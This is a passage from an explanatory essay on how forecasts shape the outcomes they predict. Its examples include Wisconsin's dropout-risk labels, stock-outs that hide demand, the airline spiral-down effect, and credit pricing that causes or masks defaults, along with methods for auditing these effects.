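The Wisconsin system estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of about three percentage points either way. It labelled a pupil high-risk if the top of this range was below 78.5%, low-risk if the bottom was above 78.5%, and moderate-risk otherwise. So a pupil with an estimate of 75.4% was usually high-risk, and one with 75.6% was moderate-risk. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. If the advice worked, the high-risk label would be self-defeating, and pupils just inside the high-risk group would graduate more often than those just outside it.

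Perdomo and colleagues studied eighth-graders within one percentage point of each boundary, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the boundary.

| Change of label | Pupils | Change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
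| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. Reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about four times as many pupils near the boundary.

The design is valid only if nothing else changes at the boundary and nobody deliberately moves pupils across it. Perdomo and colleagues found no bunching of scores on either side, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. Halving the width of the band gave an estimate of 5.7 points for the high-risk label, and doubling it gave 2.4. Both estimates are well within the margin of error, but the difference between them is a reason not to rely on the figure of five points.

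Even a precise estimate would apply only to pupils near the boundary. We could infer little from it about a pupil with a 30% chance of graduating, whose difficulties were probably obvious to the school anyway. It would also measure only the effect of the label, not of the whole system. A counsellor who looked at the underlying probabilities would treat pupils at 75.4% and 75.6% alike, so the comparison could show no effect even if the forecasts had changed what she did.

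The system consistently underestimated graduation rates. Among white pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating, roughly 80% graduated. Underestimates are to be expected if the system's warnings worked, but this 45-point gap is far larger than any effect suggested by the cut-off comparison, so most of it was probably forecasting error.

Proof of an effect would also not show that the state needed forecasts for individual pupils. Perdomo and colleagues built a simpler model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of the 11% rated most at risk by a model that also used individual records. If extra help raises the chance of graduating by about five percentage points for any pupil who is not already likely to graduate, helping either group would work about equally well.

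### Staggered roll-outs

An organisation that can't withhold a forecast permanently can introduce it in some places before others. Suppose an employment service gives forecasts to half of its offices this year and to the rest next year. Long-term unemployment falls from 30% to 26% in the early offices and from 30% to 29% in those still waiting. The estimated effect of the forecasts is a fall of three percentage points, because the one-point fall in the waiting offices suggests that unemployment in the early offices would also have fallen by one point without them.

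The estimate assumes that the two sets of offices would have changed in parallel without the forecasts. This is doubtful if the keenest managers volunteered to go first, but much safer if the service chose the order at random. It also assumes that waiting offices don't change their behaviour in anticipation. A quick roll-out leaves little time to see slow effects, because the clean comparison ends once every office has the forecasts.

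A before-and-after comparison is weaker still, because it has no waiting offices to compare against. Gower-Winter and Krempl tested a method of this type, proposed by Adam and colleagues, which looks for a change after deployment in the share of actual events that a model correctly predicts. In simulations, it detected effects less consistently than random assignment, even though it used far more data. A recession could also change a credit model's accuracy even if the forecasts had no influence.

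### Logged forecasts as model inputs

An organisation that has kept its old forecasts may be able to estimate their effect without an experiment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes training a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's traits and the forecast that person received. The analyst then varies the forecast, keeps the traits fixed and sees how the predicted outcome changes.

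Past records usually can't show whether a forecast changed the outcome if the model that made the forecasts followed a fixed rule. Suppose the bank's loss on a borrower equals her debt plus half of the forecast loss, and the forecast always equals her debt. Every loss is then 1.5 times the debt. The records would look the same if the forecast had no effect, or if it accounted for the whole loss, so more data of the same kind won't help.

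Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which the method can work:

- **The forecasts contain some randomness.** Some organisations add noise to protect privacy, for example. Similar people then receive different forecasts, and in simulations a small amount of noise was enough.
- **The deployed model is more complicated than the direct link between traits and outcomes.** If the forecast curves with debt but debt itself affects losses in a straight line, a curve in the losses reveals the forecast's influence. The analyst has to know that the direct link is straight.
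- **The forecasts are labels, and everything else changes smoothly.** The jump at each boundary then reveals the label's effect, as in Wisconsin. Applying the result far from the boundary requires that the label affect everyone equally.

The simulations used census records with artificial effects added. When one of the conditions held, including the forecast as an input let the second model accurately predict how people would fare under a new forecasting model. When none held, including it made the predictions worse than leaving it out. An analyst who adds the forecast without checking why forecasts varied may therefore make the predictions worse.

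Perdomo and colleagues also tried this method in Wisconsin. Adding the old scores and labels to a model that predicts graduation raised its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks pupils, only from 0.862 to 0.863. This is weak evidence that the forecasts had no effect, because the only variation came from the state's yearly retraining, which may have changed the forecasts too little for the method to work.

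### When one forecast affects several people

These methods usually assume that a forecast about one person doesn't affect anybody else's outcome. This assumption can fail when users learn from the forecasts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a trial in which a single judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases only. If the judge learned from the scores to worry more about a defendant's age, that would also affect decisions in the odd-numbered cases. The two sets of decisions would become more alike, and the trial would understate the effect of the scores.

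One remedy is to randomise the judges, doctors or offices instead of the cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that trials of forecasts differ from drug trials because the physician sees the alert, but the trial measures whether the patient does better.

Randomising users rather than cases requires more cases, because cases with the same user tend to have similar outcomes. If each caseworker has 50 clients whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, a standard adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 199 cases per group from the earlier table become about 690, or 14 caseworkers per group. In a trial of dropout warnings that Perdomo and colleagues cite, the US Department of Education randomised 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools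 with warnings, but the trial found no effect on other measures, such as suspensions and low grades.

A forecast about one person can also change the outcome for another. If an employment service has a fixed number of training places, labelling Ben "high risk" may give him a place that Anna would have had. Labelled workers would then do better than unlabelled ones in a trial, even if the label only moved the benefit from one person to another. Randomising whole offices, each with its own training places, would avoid this error.

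The Sunday forecaster could toss a coin each week to decide whether to publish. Randomising which drivers see the forecast would not help, because they all share the same jam. If jams form on 80% of Sundays without a published forecast and 20% with one, about a dozen Sundays of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference.

### False and withheld warnings

Random forecasts mislead the people who rely on them. In lending, they would require setting interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say current regulation prohibits. For coma patients, they would be indefensible. A false "high risk" label can hurt a student even when it brings extra help. Kennise Perry, a former Wisconsin pupil, told The Markup of the labels from the state's dropout algorithm, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into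 Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023).

A milder design would randomise only where the model's prediction is uncertain. Wisconsin could have randomly assigned "moderate" or "high" labels to pupils whose range included the cut-off. Either label would have been consistent with the model's margin of error, and the state could have measured the label's effect. But the results would apply only to borderline pupils.

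Withholding a real forecast deceives nobody, but it may deny someone help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without a holdout group, whose forecasts are withheld, the model gradually becomes less accurate for everyone. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and think it is strongest where usual care is good and the stakes are low, as with tooth decay. The case for a holdout group is also strong before anybody knows whether the forecast helps. When Grimon and Mills ran their trial, critics feared that such tools would entrench bias, so it was not obvious which families were better off.

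Consent is harder to arrange. Social workers can agree to take part in a trial, but many families never learn that someone reported them, so they can't be asked. An outside ethics board can partly stand in for them, particularly if it can stop the trial when one group is clearly doing worse.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that when an effect is too small to find and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless some other method can detect the effect. That seems too strict for a forecast whose errors do little harm and can be reversed, but it is more persuasive for decisions that nobody can undo.

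### What an auditor needs on record

All these tests depend on records that organisations often fail to keep. Wisconsin ran its warning system from 2012 to 2023, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response. If the high-risk label raised graduation rates, the state can't tell whether tutoring, counselling or something else was responsible.

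For each forecast, an auditor needs the following:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The forecast as the user saw it, with any label and cut-off | A label may influence people differently from the probability behind it |
| The time of the forecast | The forecast can't have caused an action that came before it |
| The recipient, and whether they opened it | An unread forecast changes nothing |
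| The action taken, and the reason | It shows how the forecast could have affected the outcome |
| The outcome, and who measured it | The user may have influenced the measurement |
| The model version | A change of model can look like a change in the world |
| The forecasts for actions not taken | They may have determined the decision |

The auditor also needs the traits that the model used and, if chance decided who received a forecast, the probability of each assignment.

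Partial records can be misleading. Wisconsin's log of visits to the system goes back only to 2018, because a software change made the earlier data unavailable. It records which district logged on but not which school. Since one visit was enough to download every pupil's score, the number of visits is a poor measure of how much anyone used the scores.

The reason for an action is the hardest item to collect, because busy staff may tick whichever box comes first. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs together with advisers' descriptions of how they used them. Similarly, Grimon and Mills used social workers' meeting notes to work out how the score had changed the discussion.

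A forecast for an action not taken is easy to store, but it can't be checked until someone takes that action in a comparable case. If the government in the lockdown example later faces a similar outbreak and doesn't impose a lockdown, an auditor can see which of the two epidemiologists was closer about the risk without one, provided both wrote down their numbers beforehand.

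## Demand forecasts and the sales they limit

A shop that runs out of strawberries at noon knows how many it sold, but not how many more it could have sold. It can't sell more than it stocks, and it usually decides how much to stock from a demand forecast. A forecast that is too low can therefore come true because it left the shop with too little to sell. A forecast that is too high is easier to catch because it leaves unsold stock.

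Suppose daily demand is 80, 100 or 120 units, each equally likely, and the shop throws away whatever it doesn't sell. At first it orders 100 a day. When customers want 120 it still sells only 100, so its sales average (80 + 100 + 100) / 3, or 93.3. If the shop uses that average as its demand forecast and orders that amount every day of the next season, its average sales fall below 93.3.

| Season | Forecast and daily order | Average sales | Forecast minus sales | Average demand lost per day |
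|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The forecast becomes more accurate every season while the shop loses more customers. When the forecast is 80, the shop sells out every day and sales match the forecast exactly. A lower forecast would match too, since a shop that orders 50 sells 50. Every number from 0 to 80 is therefore a fixed point, and all of them would have the same accuracy record.

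*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows a similar decline in a simulation, where a standard forecasting method kept lowering the stock after the product had sold out. The paper calls this result unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct such forecasts by hand, but that safeguard exists only where a manager still reviews the orders.

### Cheap seats and full fares

Airlines can lose revenue in a similar way even if they never turn a customer away. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how wrong assumptions about customers can make an airline's full-fare sales and revenue fall from one flight to the next.

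An airline that sells the same kind of seat at two fares reserves some seats for full-fare customers, and stops selling cheap tickets when only the reserved seats are left. A standard rule from 1972 is to reserve one more seat as long as the chance of selling it at the full fare exceeds the cheap fare divided by the full fare. With fares of 100 and 400, a seat is worth reserving if that chance is above 25%. The rule requires a forecast of full-fare demand, and assumes that this demand doesn't depend on how many cheap seats are on sale.

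Many people who would pay the full fare will take a cheap seat if they can get one. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a student thesis (Eijken, 2009), gives an example. A plane has 60 seats, and each flight attracts 50 customers who would pay the full fare of 400 but prefer the cheap fare of 100. The airline first reserves every seat for full-fare customers, so all 50 pay 400. It concludes that full-fare demand is 50 and reserves 50 seats on the next flight, which leaves ten to sell at the cheap fare. Ten customers take them, and the airline records a full-fare demand of 40. After three such flights, 40 is the typical figure in its records, so it reserves only 40 seats and sells 20 cheap ones.

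| Flights | Seats reserved | Full-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 5,000 |

After that the airline reserves no seats. It forecasts that nobody will pay the full fare, and nobody does, although all 50 passengers on every flight would have paid it. Counting customers more carefully wouldn't help, because the airline already sees all of them. It mistakenly treats full-fare demand as a fact about customers alone, when that demand also depends on how many cheap seats the airline offers. The spiral in this example requires spare seats. With more than 60 customers per flight, the number of reserved seats would rise instead.

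Updating a wrong model can be worse than leaving it alone. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulate a 100-seat flight on which the best number of seats to reserve for full-fare customers is 95. The airline's model leaves out customers who would buy either ticket and recommends reserving 70. When the airline keeps revising the forecast from its full-fare sales, the number of reserved seats falls to the worst possible value.

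Eijken simulated the obvious remedy, a model that allows for customers who switch between fares, and found that it weakened the spiral but did not end it. He also points out that a method can avoid the spiral and still earn little, so avoiding it is not the real aim.

### Estimating the demand nobody saw

Statisticians call a sold-out day censored, because it shows that demand was at least as high as the stock but not how much higher. Most corrections estimate the missing demand from days with more stock. The best-known is the Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from the study of survival times. For each level of demand, it uses only days when the shop had more than that in stock and calculates how often demand stopped at that level.

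Suppose the shop orders 100 units on half its days and 130 on the other half, chosen at random. Demand is 80 on a third of all days. When the shop orders 130 and demand exceeds 80, demand is equally likely to be 100 or 120. The method assumes the same split on days when the shop sold out of 100 units, so it correctly gives each level of demand a one-third chance.

This works only if the shop has sometimes ordered enough. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, study a seller who must balance the cost of unsold goods against the cost of lost sales. They prove that the seller can reliably learn the best order from sales data only if the largest past order was bigger than the best one. Otherwise, some avoidable loss remains however much data the seller collects. If a lost sale costs the shop three times as much as an unsold unit, its best order is 120.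 A shop that has never ordered more than 100 can't learn this from its sales, because its records look the same whether customers on sold-out days wanted 100 units or 500. The Kaplan–Meier method gives no estimate beyond the largest past order, and it performed poorly in Hssaine and Sinclair's experiments when the best order was above that level.

The well-stocked days must also resemble the others, and a forecast can prevent that. Suppose a shop orders 130 when it expects a busy day and 100 when it expects a quiet one. Demand is 100 or 120 on busy days and 80 or 100 on quiet ones, with all four cases equally likely. The Kaplan–Meier method then treats sold-out quiet days like busy ones, and estimates that demand is 120 on 37.5% of days, when the true figure is 25%. An analyst who knew the forecasts could analyse the two kinds of day separately, but shops don't always keep their forecasts.

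In *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, Chen, Jin and Qin (2026) calculate what a shop can still conclude about demand when it has lost the forecasts behind its orders. In their example, at most one customer a day wants an item. The shop has it in stock on 40% of days and sells it on half of those. If the odds that somebody wanted it on out-of-stock days could be up to 11 times higher or lower than on in-stock days, then somebody wanted it on anywhere from 25% to 75% of all days. Under the costs they assume, the shop should stock the item if the true figure is at one end of this range but not if it is at the other, and more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

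The factor of 11 is a judgment that can't be checked against the sales records, and too small a factor gives false confidence. In one simulation, the true factor was 3 but the analyst assumed 1.5. The calculated range contained the true demand 98.5% of the time with 100 records but only 25.4% of the time with 1,000, because the extra data narrowed the range around the wrong answer.

Customers who switch products cause a further error. If strawberries run out and some people buy raspberries instead, raspberry sales overstate the demand for raspberries. The usual corrections ignore this, so Rodrigues (2025), in *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling*, proposes a model in which unmet demand moves to similar products. In tests that included retail sales and shared bikes, the model estimated true demand better than the usual corrections did.

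### How well the corrections work

In one of the largest public tests, *FreshRetailNet-50K*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) released hourly sales and stock records for 863 perishable products at 898 stores from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer. Fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the morning delivery, but 26% were by eight in the evening. The researchers trained models to estimate the missing demand using hours when the product was available, then trained forecasting models on the completed records.

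| Products | Total error as a share of sales, before and after | Average bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31.8% → 29.0% | −7.4% → +2.6% |
| Fast sellers | 28.0% → 23.0% | −11.5% → +0.9% |
| Slow sellers | 37.0% → 37.3% | −1.7% → +7.8% |

The table shows results for the paper's best forecasting model, combined with the method that filled in missing hours most accurately. The correction clearly helped with fast sellers. For slow sellers, it replaced a small underestimate with a larger overestimate, probably because a model can learn little from a few sales a day.

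These results come only from periods when products were in stock, because nobody knows the true demand when they were out of stock. Wang and colleagues tested the first step directly by hiding some sales from in-stock hours and asking seven methods to reconstruct them. The best had a total error of 28% and almost no bias, while the worst underestimated the hidden sales by 60%. This test may still overstate the methods' accuracy, because products tend to run out when demand is unusually high, and sales from in-stock hours may not show how high it was.

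*Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) reports that two existing corrections only partly recovered the demand for shared vehicles such as scooters, though it was comparing them with its own methods. A correction generally seems better than treating sales as demand when a product sells quickly and the shop often has plenty of it, but the shop still needs enough stock on some days to see what customers want.

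### Forecasts, plans and targets

Companies often use one number as a forecast of what they expect, a plan for what they will do, and a target for what they want their staff to achieve. The three can reasonably differ. A shop that expects demand of 100 units might order 120, because lost sales cost more than unsold stock, and ask its sales team to sell 110.

If a shop uses "the forecast" to mean both its prediction and its sales target, nobody can tell what a miss means. Staff who are judged on a number work to meet it, for example by offering discounts in the last week of the quarter. If sales reach 110, a forecast of 100 looks too low, although it may have been right about sales without the discounts. If the forecaster had published 110 and managers had adopted it as the target, the same discounts would have made the forecast self-fulfilling.

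People also adjust forecasts to influence the plan. *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017) describes a global pharmaceutical company whose three-month-ahead forecasts exceeded demand by 16.2% on average. The sales staff expected higher forecasts to lead to more production, and more stock meant more sales and larger bonuses. Their forecasts still rose and fell with demand, so they hadn't made the numbers up.

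A manufacturer of agricultural chemicals tried to reduce this bias by making forecasts easier to inspect. SF Magazine's *Demand Forecasts in Organizational Planning*, by researchers who studied the change, explains that sales managers had to separate predictable sales from those that depended on events such as the weather, and give each event a probability. Only events rated at least 90% likely counted towards the official forecast. Production planners could see events rated between 60% and 90% but left them out of the plan. Overestimation fell, except for products that the company lacked the resources to make in full. Openness alone was apparently not enough for those products, where sales managers had the most to gain from exaggerating demand.

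Companies can also pay bonuses for accurate forecasts. A pilot project that the University of Cologne ran with a pharmaceutical company showed that such bonuses can improve forecasts. SF Magazine reports that these bonuses are uncommon, probably because companies fear that sales managers will spend less effort on selling. If a company measures accuracy against sales, the bonus would also reward a forecast low enough to make the product sell out.

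### A fair score for a demand forecaster

In the shop example, suppose the company compares forecasts with sales. A forecaster who knows the average demand and reports 100 has an average error of 6.7 units a day, while one who reports 80 has no error. Leaving out the sold-out days makes the comparison even less fair. With 100 units in stock, the shop has some left over only when demand is 80, so the honest forecast looks 20 units too high on every day still counted.

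A better score uses the fact that demand on a sold-out day was at least as high as the stock. The forecaster gives a probability for each level of demand. If stock remains, the score depends on the probability she gave to the exact number sold. If the product sells out, it depends on the probability she gave to demand at or above the stock. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) trains a forecasting model this way, using the negative logarithm of the probability as the loss.

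This scoring is fair when two forecasters face the same stock, but not when each forecast determines its own stock. If a forecaster says demand is always 80, the shop orders 80 and sells out every day. She gave a 100% chance to demand of at least 80, so her loss is zero. The honest forecaster gives each level of demand a one-third chance, the shop orders 100, and her average loss is 0.64.

The remedy is to grade forecasts on days when they didn't limit the stock. Chen and colleagues describe an audit that records the intended order, then chooses at random when to reveal the full demand. A shop could do this by ordering 130 on randomly chosen days, which serve much the same purpose as a holdout group. The forecaster who always says 80 would then be wrong two days out of three. The extra stock costs little for tinned soup and more for strawberries, but a shop can limit the waste by testing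 only a few days a month.

The score should also allow for actions that change demand. In the Dingdong data, the typical promotion raised sales by 43%, so a forecaster who was told to expect full price shouldn't be penalized when the shop runs a discount. An airline's forecaster should make a conditional forecast, estimating full-fare sales for each possible number of cheap seats. The decision about how many units to order or seats to reserve should be scored separately, counting both lost sales and waste.

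None of this is possible if the records show only daily sales. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, gives different labels to a day with no customers, a closed shop, a stock-out and a missing data feed, all of which might otherwise appear as zero. It also keeps the original entry when someone fills in an estimate. The time of each stock-out matters too, because it shows which later customers had a choice of products. Weekly totals hide most of this. Wang and colleagues note that a one-day stock-out typically lowers the week's sales by only about 10%, which is easy to mistake for a slow week.

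## Credit scores and the defaults they cause or hide

A lender can make two kinds of mistake that don't show up in its records. If it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, it never finds out, because she has no loan to repay. If it accepts her but charges more because of a bad score, the extra cost may make her default, and the score then looks right. For simplicity, a score here means the forecast chance of default, so a high score is bad, unlike in many commercial scoring systems.

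### Two accurate scores for one borrower

Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default at 26% interest and a 16% chance at 35%. The lender charges the higher rate to anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 12%. If the model predicts 10%, she gets the low rate, and borrowers like her default 10% of the time. If it predicts 16%, she gets the high rate, and they default 16% of the time. Both predictions are fixed points, meaning each is accurate once the lender acts on it, so the lender's record can't show which one was justified.

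A small error in the first score can determine the final score, because retraining would move a first score of 11.5% to 10% and one of 12.5% to 16%.

The lender may have no financial reason to look into this. If a default loses the whole of a one-year loan of 1,000, the lender expects to get back 0.9 × 1,260 = 1,134 at the low rate and 0.84 × 1,350 = 1,134 at the high one. But among 1,000 such borrowers, the high rate causes 60 more defaults, and each of the 840 who repay pays 90 more.

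Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest forecasting default separately for each interest rate. The lender could then compare the two forecasts and see that the high rate gains it nothing. But if it has always charged such borrowers the high rate, it has no record of how they behave at the low one. It could find out by giving the low rate to a random half of the borrowers who score above 12%. With about 480 borrowers in each half, double the number from Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 10% and 16%.

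### Lenders that set prices at random

Even when a lender assigns interest rates at random, comparing defaults at high and low rates can mislead. A high advertised rate puts off people who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere, so those who accept it may be riskier to begin with. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated this effect from the effect of the rate itself, working with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year.

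The lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these, 4,348 borrowed. After a client accepted the offer and a loan officer approved it, software revealed a lower rate in 41% of cases, so clients who had agreed to the same offer paid different rates. The lender also told a random 47% that they would keep their rate on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

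The interest rate on the current loan had little visible effect on repayment. In most of the eight estimates, lower rates went with fewer repayment problems, but only one estimate was even marginally significant. About 12% of loans went to collection, typically after three months of missed payments. The average discount, 3.5 percentage points a month, lowered that share by an estimated 0.35 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly four points to a rise of three.

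The promise about future loans worked better. It reduced default by 13% to 21% of its average level, depending on the measure, without making the current loan cheaper. This suggests another way a bad score could cause the default it predicts. A borrower who expects poor terms on her next loan even if she repays this one has less reason to repay.

These clients had all repaid before, and most of the loans lasted only four months, so there was little time for a high price to hurt repayment. The experiment also offered only discounts from the normal rate, which are easier to justify than random increases, so it did not test the price rises that a bad score brings. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of policies against poverty, reports that when the same lender charged more than its standard rates, fewer people borrowed and repayment got worse. Repayment could have worsened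 because of the higher price, riskier borrowers or both.

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders annual interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months from March 2007. It also set their minimum monthly payment at either 5% or 10% of the debt. The department that set credit limits didn't know who had which terms.

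Of the cardholders who paid 45% interest with the lower minimum payment, 19% defaulted during the experiment. Cutting the rate to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points. The cut had no detectable effect on default among the newest customers, who had held the card for less than a year and defaulted about twice as often as the longest-standing customers. Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 points during the experiment, perhaps because it left people short of cash. It lowered default by about one point in the years afterwards, perhaps because they had built up less debt.

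Castellanos and colleagues also asked Mexican regulators and outside experts to forecast the effect of the rate cut over 18 months. They compared the cut's effect with that of losing a job, looking at workers whose employers had cut many jobs to avoid counting people who lost theirs for reasons that also made them bad borrowers.

| Over 18 months | Change in default |
|---|---|
| Rate cut from 45% to 15%, as measured | −1.0 points |
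| The same cut, as experts forecast it | −5 points |
| The same cut, as regulators forecast it | −8.6 points |
| Loss of a formal job | +7.6 points |

The rate cut probably had so little effect because it saved borrowers little money. Losing 1,000 pesos over 18 months raised default by a similar amount, 0.36 to 0.51 points, whether the cause was a higher rate, a higher minimum payment or a lost job.

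This is the best evidence on the price effect, but everyone in the experiment already had the card, and all the rates were below the usual 55%. A credit card also lets people put off paying most of what they owe, so a high rate may strain their finances more slowly than it would on a loan with fixed instalments.

### How much of an error the price can hide

Economists measure the price effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in default divided by the percentage change in the interest rate. Castellanos and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.20, and put the earlier South African result at 0.27. They cite two studies of other kinds of loan that found much larger elasticities, 1.8 and 2.2. The example of the borrower with two accurate scores assumes about 1.5.

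That example mostly fails with the Mexican elasticity. Raising her rate from 26% to 35% would increase her chance of default from 10% to only about 10.5%. A score of 16% would be too high, and since 10.5% is below the cut-off, retraining would return her to the low rate. Only borrowers whose chance of default at the low rate was between about 11.4% and 12% would have two accurate scores.

Most lenders charge more than two prices. Suppose a lender adds two points of interest for each point of score, and a borrower's score is five points too high, so she pays ten points more interest. In the Mexican experiment, an increase of that size raised default by 0.84 points, which would leave her score about 4.2 points too high. The higher rate would hide about a sixth of the error, and an ordinary calibration check on enough similar borrowers would find the rest. But if the elasticity were 2, the extra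 interest would raise default by about eight points, and a score that was originally too high would look too low.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who claim that credit scores can end up "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". The experiments support the claim that scores can add to borrowers' distress, but not the idea that the price of a single loan usually causes most of it. In Mexico, 16.5% of cardholders would have defaulted even at the lowest interest rate.

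Citron and Pasquale, however, look beyond a single loan, arguing that a bad score also raises the cost of insurance and makes it harder to find work. If defaults depend on how much cash borrowers have, as the Mexican results suggest, these effects add up, and a score that cost someone her job could do several times as much damage as one that tripled her interest rate. Neither experiment tested this, or what happens to people whom a lender turns away.

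### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders deciding whom to accept, like doctors of coma patients, discover only those forecasting mistakes that were too hopeful.

Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on paper. A loan officer talks to each of them, accepts 600 and refuses 400, and 60 of those accepted default. The lender's records can't show how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. If the officer's choices had nothing to do with risk, about 40 would have, and the default rate for the whole group would be 10%. If she noticed warning signs that the form left out, perhaps 120 would have, and the rate would be 18%.

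Techniques for filling this gap go by the name of reject inference. Each one replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption.

| Method | What the lender does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Applies a model of accepted applicants to refused ones | People with the same recorded traits default equally often, whether accepted or refused |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones | The same, and that it has accepted some people of every kind |
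| Parcelling | Sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a higher default rate in each band than for accepted ones | It has chosen the right increase |
| Joint modelling | Models its own decisions together with defaults | The unrecorded influences on both follow a particular statistical pattern |
| Outside records | Looks at how refused applicants repaid other lenders | They would have repaid this loan in the same way |

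The last method at least uses real behaviour. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, studied it with a nationally representative sample of credit records and found that ignoring refused applicants significantly affects the accuracy of forecasts. But some refused applicants don't get a loan anywhere, and those who do may pay a different price, which would reintroduce the price effect.

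Part of the problem goes away if software makes every decision from recorded data, because no loan officer can then act on something the records leave out. This makes the first assumption in the table much more plausible, but manual overrides undo the improvement. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse applicants because of a court judgment over a debt when the model doesn't take such judgments into account. Even without overrides, if the software always refuses a certain kind of applicant, there are no repayment records for that kind, and the model has to extrapolate from other kinds.

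Kozodoi and colleagues tested reject inference on an unusual set of small consumer loans. The lender had approved some of them at random, so the researchers could test machine-learning models on people whom a normal policy would have refused. Reject inference improved the models only modestly. Testing the models on accepted applicants alone gave misleading results, because a previous model had rated those applicants the safest.

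They had more success estimating how good a model is. Their method starts from a prior estimate of each refused applicant's chance of default, fills in the missing outcomes at random according to those chances, scores the model, and averages the scores over many repetitions. Using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. The prior estimates are still assumptions, but the lender at least has to state them.

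### Lending to a random few

The direct remedy is for lenders to accept some applicants they would otherwise refuse based on the model. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 10,000 applicants a year, but gives 300 of them, chosen at random, one-year loans of 1,000 at 35% interest. Ignoring its own borrowing costs, the lender breaks even on these loans if about 26% default.

| Default rate among the refused | Result on the 300 loans | What the lender learns |
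|---|---|---|
| 40% | Loss of 57,000 | The refusals were justified on average |
| 15% | Profit of 44,250 | It has been giving up about 1.5 million a year |

With 300 loans, the margin of error is four to six percentage points, small enough to distinguish either rate from 26%. An average can hide a profitable minority, so the lender might approve more people just above the cut-off and fewer of the riskiest, then correct for their different chances of approval. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) goes further and picks the refused applicants whose outcomes should improve the model most. Each costly loan then improves the model more, but the people picked this way aren't representative of refused applicants in general.

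Failed loans also hurt the borrowers. If 40% of the loans fail, 120 people end up with a debt they can't pay and a worse credit record. They asked for the loan, but the lender knew more than they did about the odds of default. It should at least exclude applicants who are almost certain to default, and be lenient with those who fall behind.

The South African lender ran a trial of this kind. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the 787 applicants in the sample had failed the lender's normal checks, but a loan officer did not consider them egregiously uncreditworthy. The lender approved a random selection of them. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, found that those who got the chance to borrow were more likely to have work and less likely to be hungry or poor. The loans were profitable, though J-PAL notes that they earned substantially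 less than loans to more creditworthy applicants.

This result supports Citron and Pasquale better than anything in the price experiments does. If a loan helps people keep their jobs, refusing it can make them worse credit risks, and a second lender that finds them out of work will think the first was right to refuse them. The result applies to borderline applicants in a market where credit was scarce, so it doesn't imply that the lender should have accepted everyone.

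### Which accurate rating to issue

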